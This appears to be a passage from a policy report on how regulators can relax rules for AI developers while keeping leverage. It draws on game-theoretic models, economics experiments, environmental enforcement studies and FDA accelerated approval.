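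The regulator does not have to be certain to act. Compliance requires a chance of withdrawal, once the regulator has detected a breach, of at least about 59%. If withdrawal is certain, a detection rate of about 16% is enough. Other changes to the example matter more than one might expect:

| Situation | Expected loss from one breach | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The strict rule returns for good | 15.5 | Yes |
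| The regulator cannot withdraw the relief | 2.0 | No |
| The regulator withdraws it half the time | 8.8 | No |
| The strict rule returns for ten periods | 10.8 | Yes |
| The strict rule returns for five periods | 7.5 | No |
| The strict rule arrives two periods late | 9.5 | No |
| The regulator wrongly finds a breach in 5% of the periods in which the developer complied | 8.6 | No |
| The discount factor is 0.8 | 8.0 | No |

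Regulators need not withdraw relief permanently, since withdrawing it for nine periods is enough. Temporary withdrawal is compatible with the approach in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, which holds that cooperation between firms and inspectors depends on enforcement that is both vengeful and forgiving.

Delay in withdrawing relief weakens the incentive to comply beyond the effect of discounting. A developer that knows the strict rule is coming has nothing left to protect, so it stops complying in the meantime. False alarms also weaken the incentive, because a developer that expects to lose its relief by mistake has less reason to comply. Hearings and appeals reduce these mistakes but slow withdrawal, and in this example the regulator can tolerate only one extra period of delay.

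The example also depends on the strict rule being harder to break than the relaxed terms. If the strict rule had the same 25% detection rate and fine of 8, the developer would ignore it and face expected fines of 2 a period, so losing the relief would not hurt. The strict rule therefore has to be one that a company cannot quietly evade, such as a requirement to get permission before each release. A longer list of duties with the same inspectors and fines would not be enough.

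Making the fallback harsher can fail to add leverage, because companies fight expensive rules harder. Heyes quotes a head of the Environmental Protection Agency saying that firms contested four out of five of his decisions in court. He also describes a model by Kambhu (1989) in which a firm can spend money either on cleaning up or on lawyers to reduce the penalty. A stricter standard leads the firm to spend more on lawyers, which can increase pollution. In the worked example, doubling the extra burden from 6 to 12 halves the chance of withdrawal that the regulator needs, to about 30%, but the regulator gains nothing if litigation cuts the actual chance by more than half.

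### Relief at once, in stages, or until a fixed date

The order of concessions matters more when they are hard to take back, as many are. Suppose the developer has two AI models, each of which costs it 16 a period under the strict rule, and relief is permanent once given. If the regulator relaxes the terms for both models at once, the developer breaks both sets of terms. If the regulator instead relaxes them for one model now and promises the same for the other after a clean period, the second concession is worth 14 a period to the developer, which plans to break those terms too and face an expected penalty of 2 instead of the cost of 16. Breaking the first model's terms now would put the second concession at risk, with an expected loss of 0.25 × (8 + 126) = 33.5, so the developer keeps those terms until it has the second concession and then breaks both sets.

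Staging permanent relief therefore postpones the problem to the last stage. It may still be worthwhile, since the regulator gains time to learn about the developer and risks less if it has misjudged the company. Drug regulators that approve a medicine before the final trials face a similar difficulty, because the manufacturer already has most of what it wanted. A regulator can keep some leverage by making the earlier stages revocable, or by withholding the concession the developer values most for as long as the regulator needs the developer to follow the terms.

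A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless someone renews it. When the measure is a relaxation, the clause helps the regulator because the strict rule returns if officials do nothing, so the industry has to win a renewal. But if the relief ends on that date whatever the developer does, the developer gains nothing from good conduct near the end. With the numbers above, it keeps to the terms at first and breaks them in the last five periods. The EU's year of good faith had this weakness because it ended for all signatories at once. A better design would let relief expire by default and renew it only for developers with a clean record.

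Staged duties reverse the order, with the regulator conceding first and the developer's obligations starting later. Companies often need the time to hire staff and build tests, but they can also use it to lobby for a weaker law, as EDRi warned about the EU's duties for high-risk AI. The developer's obligations take effect only if the law survives until the start date.

Snapback clauses address a different weakness, that someone can usually block a decision to withdraw relief. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes a good comparison from world trade law. Under the GATT, each party to a dispute could veto a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once in the agreement's history. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced it, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, and permission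 to retaliate follows automatically if the offender neither stops nor pays compensation.

The voting rule can matter more than the members' resolve. Suppose four governments must decide whether to withdraw a developer's relief, and each has an independent 20% chance of objecting. If all four must agree to withdraw it, the chance of withdrawal is 41%, below the 59% required in the worked example. If the relief instead ends unless all four agree to keep it, withdrawal is almost certain. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this kind of rule, called a snapback, to restore sanctions. But a near-automatic penalty also follows a mistaken or trivial finding, so the parties have to define the trigger much more carefully.

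### Why companies want the regulator bound too

Developers also fear that if they show they can meet a target cheaply, the regulator may set a harder one next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives a company a reason to perform less well than it could, or to hide how well it is doing.

Suppose, in the worked example, that a detected breach is certain to bring back the strict rule. If the developer thinks there is more than about a 6% chance each period that the rule will return even without a breach, the relief is no longer worth protecting and the developer breaks the terms. The developer therefore has to believe that the regulator will probably tighten the rule after a breach and almost certainly won't otherwise.

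Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*, examined whether regulators in four countries could offer flexibility in environmental agreements and threaten to withdraw it. They argue that such agreements require regulators to have discretion, because without it they can do neither. Economists usually argue instead that governments make their promises believable by limiting their own discretion.

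The United States is their clearest case. Its only major agreement of this type, Project XL, let individual factories choose how to meet targets stricter than existing standards. But Congress had not given the Environmental Protection Agency clear authority to relax its rules, and citizens could go to court to challenge any flexibility it granted. The agency could not easily threaten stricter rules either, because these needed support from Congress, which the president's party often did not control.

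In Germany, governments could usually count on parliament to back a threat. The main industry associations promised in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signalled that it would hold back an energy tax. In the Netherlands, the government signed more than 100 agreements after parliamentary approval, and the authorities could enforce them in the civil courts. Dutch environmental groups took part in the talks and increasingly monitored the results, which made them less likely to attack a deal afterwards.

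France had about 20 agreements, and officials openly planned to tighten requirements later. They used the agreements as trials for legislation, and companies signed partly to influence that legislation. This suggests that companies can accept future tightening if they know about it in advance and have a say in it.

The comparison is better evidence about which deals governments can make than about which deals companies keep. Delmas and Terlaak rate France's institutions as more favourable than Germany's, yet Germany had about 90 voluntary agreements, most of them negotiated. They also concede that many German targets were not very demanding. Their two requirements are still useful for checking AI deals. The European Commission can offer gentle enforcement on its own authority, but it cannot promise that the AI Act will stay as it is, because Parliament and the member states decide that. Similarly,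 an American state cannot promise a stable rule if Congress may override it.

### Coalitions and the trouble with shallow agreements

When several governments set the terms together, they also have to keep their promises to each other. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models such cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt, each holding out for the version it prefers, and then enforce it.

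For the second phase, let *z* be what a state gains each year from cooperation, and *a* what it gains each year by cheating while the others cooperate. The others notice after a detection lag Δ, and cooperation then ends for good, which costs the cheat *c* a year. If *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future, it keeps the agreement only if

*r* × Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)].

If *z* = 0.5, *a* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5, for example, the right-hand side is about 0.69, and at a discount rate of 10% a year the agreement survives a detection lag of almost seven years. A state whose share of the benefits is only 0.2 has more reason to cheat, so its limit is about four years. An agreement that heavily favours some members is therefore easier to break.

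A long view of the future makes agreements easier to enforce, but Fearon's main finding is that it also makes them slower to reach. If the terms will last for decades, slightly better ones are worth a long wait. In one of his examples, where states lose far more by failing to cooperate than they could gain from better terms, a 10% discount rate gives a 63% chance of agreement within a year, even in the slowest equilibrium. Halving the discount rate would double the expected wait.

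Fearon also warns against judging enforcement by the agreements we observe, because states that expect cheating will not bargain seriously and may instead sign something vague for political reasons. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about treaties that members keep. They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly comply with treaties although punishment is rare. These scholars attributed most breaches to unclear wording or limited capacity, and preferred advice and technical help to sanctions.

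Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but explain it differently. They compare treaties to school orchestras, which make few mistakes if they choose easy music. They judge a treaty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of a tariff treaty, deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

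A coalition that relaxes its requirements to get more signatures may see very good compliance but learn little about its leverage. A shallow agreement is easier to enforce, so a coalition with weak sanctions may be right to choose one, but it would be wrong to expect the same compliance after making the terms harder.

Members may also decline to help punish a violator. Downs and colleagues note that domestic politics discouraged the United States from responding even to known or suspected Japanese violations of the Washington Naval Treaty. In trade, they argue, leaders prefer modest penalties because they expect to break the rules themselves when an important industry asks for protection. An AI coalition could have the same problem if each government wants to be able to protect its own leading company.

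One of their cases shows a way to avoid this problem. For more than 20 years, oil tankers discharged between 3 and 30 times the legal limit at sea. From 1978, a new treaty required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port, and ports could detain or turn away ships that lacked a certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. The agreement was not shallow, since the tanks were expensive, but breaches were easy to see and ports could punish them without every member acting. The EU can similarly take an AI model off its own market, though a model's safety is much harder to inspect than a tank.

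### When the technology changes within months

Most of these arguments come from industries where a rule stays relevant for many years. If a new generation of AI models makes a rule obsolete, the developer no longer cares whether the strict or the relaxed version applies, which has the same effect as a sunset date. In the worked example, if both sides expect the rule to be obsolete within five periods, the developer breaks the terms from the start.

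Faster inspection can solve much of this problem. Suppose each period is a year and the rule has two years left. If the regulator inspects every quarter instead of every year, with the same 25% chance of detection and the same fine each time, the developer complies with the terms until the last two quarters. The regulator would also have to restore the strict rule within a quarter, and a contested legal process can take longer. Frequent inspection also carries a risk. Heyes describes a model of his own in which it leads companies to invest in being hard to inspect, whereas more thorough inspection leads them to make their operations easier to see into. An AI regulator that asks for a quick report every month may therefore learn less than one with deep access twice a year.

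Harrington's scheme depends less on how long a rule lasts, because the regulator can reward good conduct at the next inspection. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes basing inspection on whether firms have adopted cleaner technology as well as on past compliance, and finds that this increases deterrence. An AI regulator could similarly be more lenient with developers who install monitoring that makes later breaches easier to detect. This would also be a more durable basis for sorting developers than their record on one AI model.

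The promise not to tighten rules is harder to make. A regulator cannot honestly offer a 94% chance each year that AI rules will stay the same, and trying to would be unwise because new capabilities may require new rules. It could instead limit its reasons for tightening them. For example, it could promise to add duties when models pass a stated capability threshold, but not because a company has reported good safety results. The company would still face changing rules, but it would no longer have a reason to hide good results.

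Rapid change helps coalitions agree sooner but makes enforcement harder. If governments discount the future so heavily that a benefit a year away counts for only 37% of its value, the limit on detection lag in the example above falls from seven years to about eight months. Cheating may also bring far larger gains in AI than in trade. If a year of secret development were worth 10 instead of 1.5, the limit would be about a year even for patient governments, and about five weeks for impatient ones.

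The depth of an agreement can also change without an amendment to its text. A promise to test every new model before release requires little extra work from a company that releases one model a year and already tests it. If the company later releases a model every month, and each test takes weeks, the same promise becomes burdensome. Its good record from the first year would then be weak evidence that it will comply in the second.

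## Experiments and inspection records on whether lenient regulators are obeyed

Harrington's scheme and the models of threatened laws both assume that firms consider the future consequences of a breach when deciding whether to comply. Economists have tested this assumption in experiments with students, who were paid according to their decisions, and against the records of American factories. Factories are more like AI companies than students are, but regulators choose which factories to treat leniently, and managers choose which programmes to join. A field study therefore has to separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of differences between firms.

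### Inspection rules that reward a good record

Cason and Gangadharan asked 114 undergraduates at Purdue University to act as firms under a version of Harrington's rule. In each period, a student either complied, at a fixed cost, or did not comply and risked being inspected and fined. The lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Students in the lenient group who were caught not complying moved to the strict group. Students in the strict group who were inspected and found complying had a 10% chance of returning to the lenient group in some treatments and a 90% chance in others.

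The most informative case is a compliance cost of 200. The expected fine in the strict group was 150, so the fine alone did not make compliance worthwhile. A student who calculated correctly would still comply if doing so gave a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, but not if the chance was 10%. The table gives the share of decisions in the strict group that broke the rule, with the model's prediction in brackets.

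| Cost of complying | 10% chance of return | 90% chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| 200 | 49% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
| 375 | 81% (100%) | 64% (100%) |

At a cost of 200, the better chance of return cut violations from 49% to 37%, and from 47% to 29% later in the sessions, when students had more experience. The prospect of leniency therefore gives a regulator some leverage, but far less than the model predicts.

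Students in the lenient group broke the rule between 73% and 93% of the time whenever compliance cost 100 or more. Across both groups, at a cost of 200, students broke the rule 58% of the time when return to the lenient group was unlikely and 70% of the time when it was likely. An easy return improved conduct in the strict group, but students also spent 62% of their time in the lenient group instead of 25%. A regulator that looked only at closely watched firms would think the more generous rule was working better, even though total compliance had fallen.

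In a second experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) compared Harrington's rule with random inspections and with a rule that Friesen designed to reduce inspections. Under Friesen's rule, the regulator never inspects the lenient group and moves firms out of it at random. They found a trade-off between high compliance and few inspections. Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's rule, their students complied 12% of the time in the lenient group and 75% in the strict one, similar to the 11% and 63% in Cason and Gangadharan's most comparable treatment.

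An AI company has lawyers and finance staff, so it may calculate better than a student does in 45 minutes. But the students made expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones, and Cason and Gangadharan found that this pattern explained their choices better than risk aversion did. If companies behave at all similarly, compliance rises gradually as the expected loss from a breach grows, rather than jumping at the point where compliance becomes cheaper than a breach. In the worked example of revocable relief, the developer complied once the chance of withdrawal passed 59%. A real regulator would want a much higher chance, because even when compliance cost only 7 and was clearly the best choice, students broke the rule about one time in six.

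The experiments also bear on whether a regulator should concede smaller fines or fewer inspections. Under the condition *c* ≤ *π* × *q* × *P*, halving the fine or the number of inspections has the same effect on a risk-neutral firm. In a laboratory experiment, Friesen (2009), *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that raising the severity of punishment deters more than an equivalent rise in its probability. Studies of actual crime tend to find the opposite. Until someone explains the difference, a regulator has no firm basis for conceding a smaller fine because certainty supposedly matters more.

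### A target backed by a threatened tax

Harrington's rule concerns one firm at a time, but a threatened law would often cover a whole industry. Segerson and Wu (2006) proposed such a threat for farm runoff, where a regulator can measure the total pollution in a river but not each farm's share. The farms first get a chance to meet a target voluntarily. If they miss it, every farm pays a tax that depends on the total.

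Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006), in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, tested this idea on 138 students in groups of six. Most groups faced the threat of a tax, and the rest paid it from the start. With no policy, each member earned the most by emitting 20 units, for a group total of 120. The target was a total of 72, or 12 units each. Groups facing the threat were taxed for three rounds if they missed the target, and could then try again.

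Students had a strong incentive to meet the target, because cutting emissions to 12 cost each of them about 10 cents a round in real money, while the three taxed rounds cost each about 64 cents under the smaller threat and $2.36 under the larger one, even if the group then kept its pollution at the target. In a third version, the tax bill depended on how far the group had missed the target, with larger misses taxed more. The table shows the number of rounds, out of 18, in which each of the four groups in each version met the target voluntarily.

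| Threat | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller tax bill | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger tax bill | 0 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Bill that grows with the excess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Larger tax bill, members may talk | 18 | 14 | 18 | 18 |

Most groups that could not talk never met the target, though a group that always missed had only five chances, because each miss used up three further rounds. Most individual students had tried, with 58 of the 72 in the groups that could not talk cutting their emissions to 12 or below in the first round under the threat. But if each of six people has an 81% chance of doing enough, all six do so only about 27% of the time.

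The threat then became less effective as students saw it fail. Under the smaller tax bill, average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 units in the first half of the session to 17.3 in the second. In the taxed rounds, the same students emitted 11.1 and later 11.5 units, slightly below the target, so the tax itself still worked. The threat remained more effective in the version where the bill grew with the excess, with emissions of 12.9 and then 13.8 units. In that version, a student gained from cutting emissions even if the others did nothing.

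Letting students talk for five minutes every five rounds nearly solved the problem. The groups that talked met the target in 17 of 18 rounds on average, even though students could not make binding promises or pay each other. The only miss happened because one student typed the wrong number.

Frontier AI developers are few and their leaders know each other, so they may be more like the groups that talked. But the students agreed on a number that everyone could check after each round. AI developers would have to agree on what counts as safe enough, and they could not easily see whether a rival had met that standard. Competition law may also limit what they can discuss. A regulator can avoid the problem by holding each company responsible for its own conduct, as the EU's AI Act does.

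*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong threat. The results in the table fit that view, but each version had only four groups, so the difference between the smaller and larger tax could easily be due to chance. The published article, *Voluntary-Threat Approaches to Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010), develops the version with the growing bill and shows that a regulator can set it so that compliance is the only equilibrium. A regulator that has already softened its target can use this design to tie the fallback to the size of the failure without making the target harder.

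### Weak sanctions that people choose for themselves

Many relaxed deals, such as SB 53 with its $1 million maximum, leave a penalty too small to deter a company that thinks only of money. Supporters of such deals sometimes argue that companies will obey rules they helped to write. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002) tested a version of this argument with 102 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland.

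Students in groups of three each received 20 points, which they could keep or put into a common fund. Each point in the fund paid half a point to every member, so the group did best if everyone gave everything. But a student who kept all 20 points ended up 10 points better off than one who gave them away. A "mild" law took 4 points from anyone who gave less than 20, so a student still gained 6 by giving nothing. A "severe" law took 14 points, which turned the gain into a loss. The experimenter imposed the laws on 42 students, and the other 60 voted on the laws. Nobody played more than once with the same information or learned who the others were, so fear of a bad reputation could not explain the results.

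| Rule | Average contribution if the experimenter imposed it | Average contribution if the group voted for it |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 30% | – |
| Mild law | 38% | 64% |
| Severe law | 93% | 96% |

When the experimenter imposed the mild fine, contributions rose only from 30% to 38%, which could be chance. When a group had voted for the same fine, its members gave 64%. The severe fine worked whether the experimenter imposed it or the group voted for it.

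Students in Tyran and Feld's experiment gave more when the mild law passed than when it failed, whether or not they had voted for it. Tyran and Feld could compare the two outcomes because each student stated in advance what he or she would give under every possible result of the vote. Those who voted for the law gave 62% if it passed and 17% if it failed, while those who voted against it gave 68% and 23%. The increase was nearly the same in both groups, which counts against the objection that cooperative people vote for the law and would have contributed anyway.

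The vote seems to have worked by changing what students expected of each other. They expected the other two members to give about 25% if neither had voted for the mild law and about 95% if both had. Students who expected more from others also gave more. The published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), keeps this explanation.

Signing a code of practice resembles voting for a mild law in that each company learns which of its rivals have made the same promise. Han and colleagues' simulated developers took precautions for a similar reason. In the experiment, though, a majority vote bound everyone, including those who voted no, whereas an AI developer can refuse to sign. Its rivals also learn something from that refusal. When groups in the experiment rejected the mild law, their members gave only 22%.

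The voters were also in groups of three strangers dividing a few dollars once. A company that answers to shareholders may give less weight to what it thinks others expect, and one that deals with the same rivals for years will find out whether they kept their word. Even under a mild law chosen by vote, 42% of the students did not contribute in full. If one developer's breach can do serious harm to everyone, a severe sanction with 96% compliance is much more valuable than a popular mild one with 58%.

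### What a fine does to the firms that did not pay it

Enforcement records can make fines look ineffective because regulators fine the worst firms, which often go on to have more violations than firms that are never fined. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, a 2005 paper by the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, addresses this problem by examining how a fine against one American pulp or paper mill affected water pollution from other mills. A mill's own bad conduct can explain why it was fined, but it explains much less well why a different mill in the same state was fined.

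Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on other mills as on the mill that was fined. They detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions, such as formal notices. They attribute the effect of fines to a change in the regulator's reputation. In terms of enforcement leverage, a fine raises other firms' estimate of *q*, the chance that the regulator will penalize a breach it has seen.

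A state that starts fining may become stricter in other ways in the same year, and those changes may account for some of the two-thirds. The mills also operated under existing limits that both sides could measure. An AI regulator may have to establish what a vague duty requires in the same case where it first tries to impose a fine, which gives the company much more to contest.

The small number of firms also makes deterrence hard to measure. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 30% chance of a serious breach in a given year. Three breaches would be typical, and a fine that cut breaches by two-thirds would leave one. But even if the fine had no effect, chance would produce one breach or none in about 15% of years. Observers may therefore never be able to measure deterrence among frontier developers as Shimshack and Ward did among mills, and will have to infer it from how companies change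 their practices.

*Escalation of Scrutiny*, by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020), estimates what firms would do under rules that nobody has tried. The Environmental Protection Agency treats a first air-pollution violation mildly, but it fines repeat offenders more and may designate them "high priority violators". The paper uses plants' records to estimate how burdensome each plant found fines, the designation and investment in cleaner equipment. When it simulated a regulator that ignored plants' histories, with fines held constant, pollution damage rose by 164%.

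These rules are compulsory, so the result does not depend on which plants volunteer. Plants differ in their cleanup costs, so the model estimates a range of costs instead of one average. The 164% figure is simulated, however, and depends on plants looking ahead roughly as the model assumes. Cason and Gangadharan summarise two studies that provide more direct evidence of the same mechanism. Helland (1998) found that American paper mills caught in violation faced more frequent inspections for the next one or two quarters. Eckert (2004) found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly.

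Like Harrington's scheme, escalation assumes that a first breach is tolerable and that there will be a second. The EPA can learn from a plant's minor violations over several years before it escalates. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time, and its first serious breach could cause the harm the rules were meant to prevent.

### Did joining a voluntary programme buy fewer inspections?

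The closest field evidence on a deal with relaxed requirements comes from the EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991. Companies promised to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 joined. Participants had to file reduction plans, but no one could enforce the targets. The agency also said that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning it would neither give participants relief nor scrutinise other firms more closely.

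Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested that statement against records from 1989 to 1995 for 319 manufacturing firms and their 1,257 facilities. They estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced a facility's inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and its likelihood of facing an enforcement action by 44%. Participation also cut the firms' releases of the 17 chemicals by more than 45% of their average 1990 emissions.

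Companies appear to have expected the favour. Of the firms that joined, 42% had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10% of those that did not join. After accounting for size, industry and other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that such an action raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Firms that the regulator had left alone had less reason to want its goodwill, which fits the idea that a company values leniency only if it expects strict enforcement otherwise.

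The firms that joined were not typical, averaging about 34,000 employees against 5,000 for the others. To account for such differences, Innes and Sam first estimated how likely each firm was to join, given its size, past inspections, earlier releases and other traits. When estimating the effect on pollution, they used this result to correct for hidden traits, such as a management that was going to clean up anyway. The correction mattered, so a simple comparison of participants and non-participants would have been misleading. For inspections and enforcement actions, they tested for the same kind of hidden difference and found no sign of one. They also took account of each facility's earlier pollution and compliance record, so the fall in inspections is not just a response to cleaner plants.

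The correction depends on assumptions about hidden traits that nobody can check directly, and other researchers have reached different results. According to Innes and Sam, Khanna and Damon (1999) put the reduction due to the programme at less than 19%, while Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that it disappears after allowing for the general fall in pollution over time. The raw enforcement figures are also less dramatic than the 44%. The share of participants' facilities that faced an enforcement action in a given year rose from 5.2% in 1989–91 to 7.5% in 1992–95, while the share for non-participants rose from 6.1% to 10.6%. Enforcement therefore tightened for both groups, but less for participants.

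The timing matters for deciding when to offer relief. Between 70% and 85% of the programme's effect on pollution came in its first year, 1992. Enforcement actions against participants fell that year, but inspections hardly changed until 1993, when they began to fall. Participants did not return to their old emissions once inspections fell, but the programme brought little further reduction.

This may support trading gentler treatment for real improvements, but the EPA had two advantages that AI regulators mostly lack. Large manufacturers had to report their toxic releases to a public inventory every year, so officials could see emissions fall without visiting the plant. The companies supplied those figures themselves, and fewer inspections made false reports less risky, but the figures at least measured the releases that the programme aimed to reduce. Outsiders have begun to score AI companies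 on whether they keep their commitments, but those scores are not a yearly count of harm. The EPA also kept its ordinary legal powers throughout. It used them more leniently for firms that had promised to go beyond the law, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act relaxed the law itself.

### When promises of self-regulation lead to change

The 33/50 study gives an average for all participants. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked which companies carry out such promises, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities that had committed to self-regulation were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly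 less likely to follow through.

All the facilities compared here had made a promise, so willingness to volunteer alone cannot explain the differences between them. But facilities that promise under threat probably differ from those that promise freely. A threatened facility may only want the threat to go away, as in Glachant's model of firms that sign to delay a law. The findings therefore do not show that removing a threat would make the same facility more sincere.

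For AI, the finding on surveillance is more useful. It suggests that a regulator can be lenient with sanctions for a while if it keeps inspecting, and that large fines with little access for inspectors are less likely to get developers to do what they promised. The finding on past conduct is a problem for schemes that offer self-regulation to every developer on the same terms, because a company that has already broken its own safety commitments is a poor candidate for self-regulation.

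### Where the laboratory and the field agree and differ

Both the experiments and the inspection records favour sanctions that regulators actually use. In the experiments, students who could not talk to each other cut pollution under the threat of a tax, but they cut it further once the tax was in force. Paper mills improved when a neighbouring mill paid a fine, but showed no detectable response to a formal notice. The experiments cannot test the effect of a regulator's reputation in the way Shimshack and Ward did, because the students knew the exact chance of a fine, whereas companies have to estimate it and rely heavily on the first few cases.

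A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a new regulator's first decision can change developers' expectations. Suppose developers think the regulator is equally likely to be tough, fining 80% of the breaches it detects, or soft, fining 5%. Their estimate of *q*, the chance that a detected breach is fined, is then about 43%. If the regulator fines the first breach, the estimate rises to about 76%. If it lets the breach pass, the estimate falls to about 18%. An agency with hundreds of past cases can overlook one without much effect on its reputation. The AI Office has no such record, so each of its early decisions will affect developers' expectations more than any single fine affected those of paper mills.

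The evidence on leniency conflicts. In the laboratory, students in the lenient group broke the rule most of the time. In the 33/50 programme, participants received gentler treatment and, on Innes and Sam's estimates, polluted less. One difference is that students entered the lenient group by chance or after a single inspection and owed nothing further, while 33/50 participants filed plans and reported their releases every year. If that explains the conflict, a regulator should make leniency conditional on something it can keep observing. Another possible explanation is that the large manufacturers had to consider customers, neighbours and future regulators, and the students did not. AI developers have those concerns too, but they are also racing their rivals, and none of these studies included such a race.

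## Four bargains outside AI in which requirements were relaxed first

Authorities in other fields have made similar bargains with drug companies, carmakers, an aircraft manufacturer and a foreign government. In each of these four cases, the authority gave something up first and relied on a later sanction to enforce the other side's promises. Official records show the terms of each bargain and most of what followed.

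These four cases are more useful for seeing at what point enforcement failed than for estimating how often such bargains succeed. All four are well known partly because something went wrong, and a deal that both sides quietly kept is much less likely to lead to an official inquiry, a new law or a court case, so they are not a representative sample. They also cannot give a success rate, because one case covers hundreds of drug approvals and another covers a single contract, and people disagree about what success would mean in each. Even if the four had been drawn at random and two had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

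### Drugs approved before the final trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after the manufacturer has shown that the drug benefits patients, for example by helping them live longer. Since 1992 the agency has relaxed this requirement for some drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases, through a process called accelerated approval. The company can instead show an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, it promises to run a confirmatory trial on a timetable agreed with the FDA, usually while the drug is on sale.

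Late trials are easy to see because the FDA keeps a public database of these promises. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, reports that the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. The late trials were about 20 months overdue on average, according to Medical Economics, and the longest delay, for a burn treatment approved in 1998, was 140 months.

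The inspector general's figure of 34% probably understates how often companies missed their deadlines, because it leaves out trials that finished late and includes trials that were not yet due. A study reported by HCPLive avoided both problems by counting 100 trials that were either complete or due by September 2021. Of these, 54 were late. Companies had finished half of the late trials by then, typically a year after the deadline, but 24 were still incomplete.

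Some delays have innocent causes. Once a drug is on sale, patients can get it from their doctors and have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. But the company also has less reason to hurry. The inspector general estimated that two public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials, or about $250 million per drug per year. A failed trial would put this income at risk.

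The FDA's remaining sanction was to withdraw its approval if a trial failed or the company did not carry it out properly. Withdrawal was slow when a company resisted. The confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal. The FDA had originally reviewed the drug in 207 days and took more than four times as long to remove it, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* explains that the formal process was so burdensome that the agency usually tried to persuade companies privately to withdraw drugs themselves.

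Persuasion worked better than one might expect. The inspector general found that 13% of all accelerated approvals, or about 36, had ended in withdrawal. Half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021, so about as many drugs left the market in little more than a year as in the previous 28 years, even though Congress had not yet given the FDA any new powers. Political attention probably helped, since the FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 had caused a public dispute about the pathway. Most companies also have other drugs awaiting the agency's approval and may not want to fight it over one that has failed. Still, these withdrawals mostly show what happens after a trial has failed, and are weaker evidence of whether the FDA can make a company finish a trial on time.

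Congress changed the terms of accelerated approval in a law enacted on 29 December 2022, which Cooley's *FDORA Changes to the FDA Accelerated Approval Program* (2023) summarises. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, where the agency considers this appropriate. Companies must report their progress every six months, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it with due diligence. The procedure also covers drugs approved before the law, as the agency confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *FDA Can Apply Faster Drug Withdrawal Powers Without New Guidance* (2023).

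The first of these powers lets the FDA withhold approval, the concession a company values most, until the trial has begun. Evidence from cancer drugs supports the change. AgencyIQ's *Four things to watch on accelerated approval as we head into 2023* reports that FDA officials found the agency typically confirmed a drug's benefit within five years when a trial was already running at the time of approval. When no trial was running, the agency took longer both to confirm a benefit and to withdraw a drug that had none. Companies that start early may also be better organised or more confident in their drugs, so the new rule may not speed up every trial by as much as this comparison suggests.

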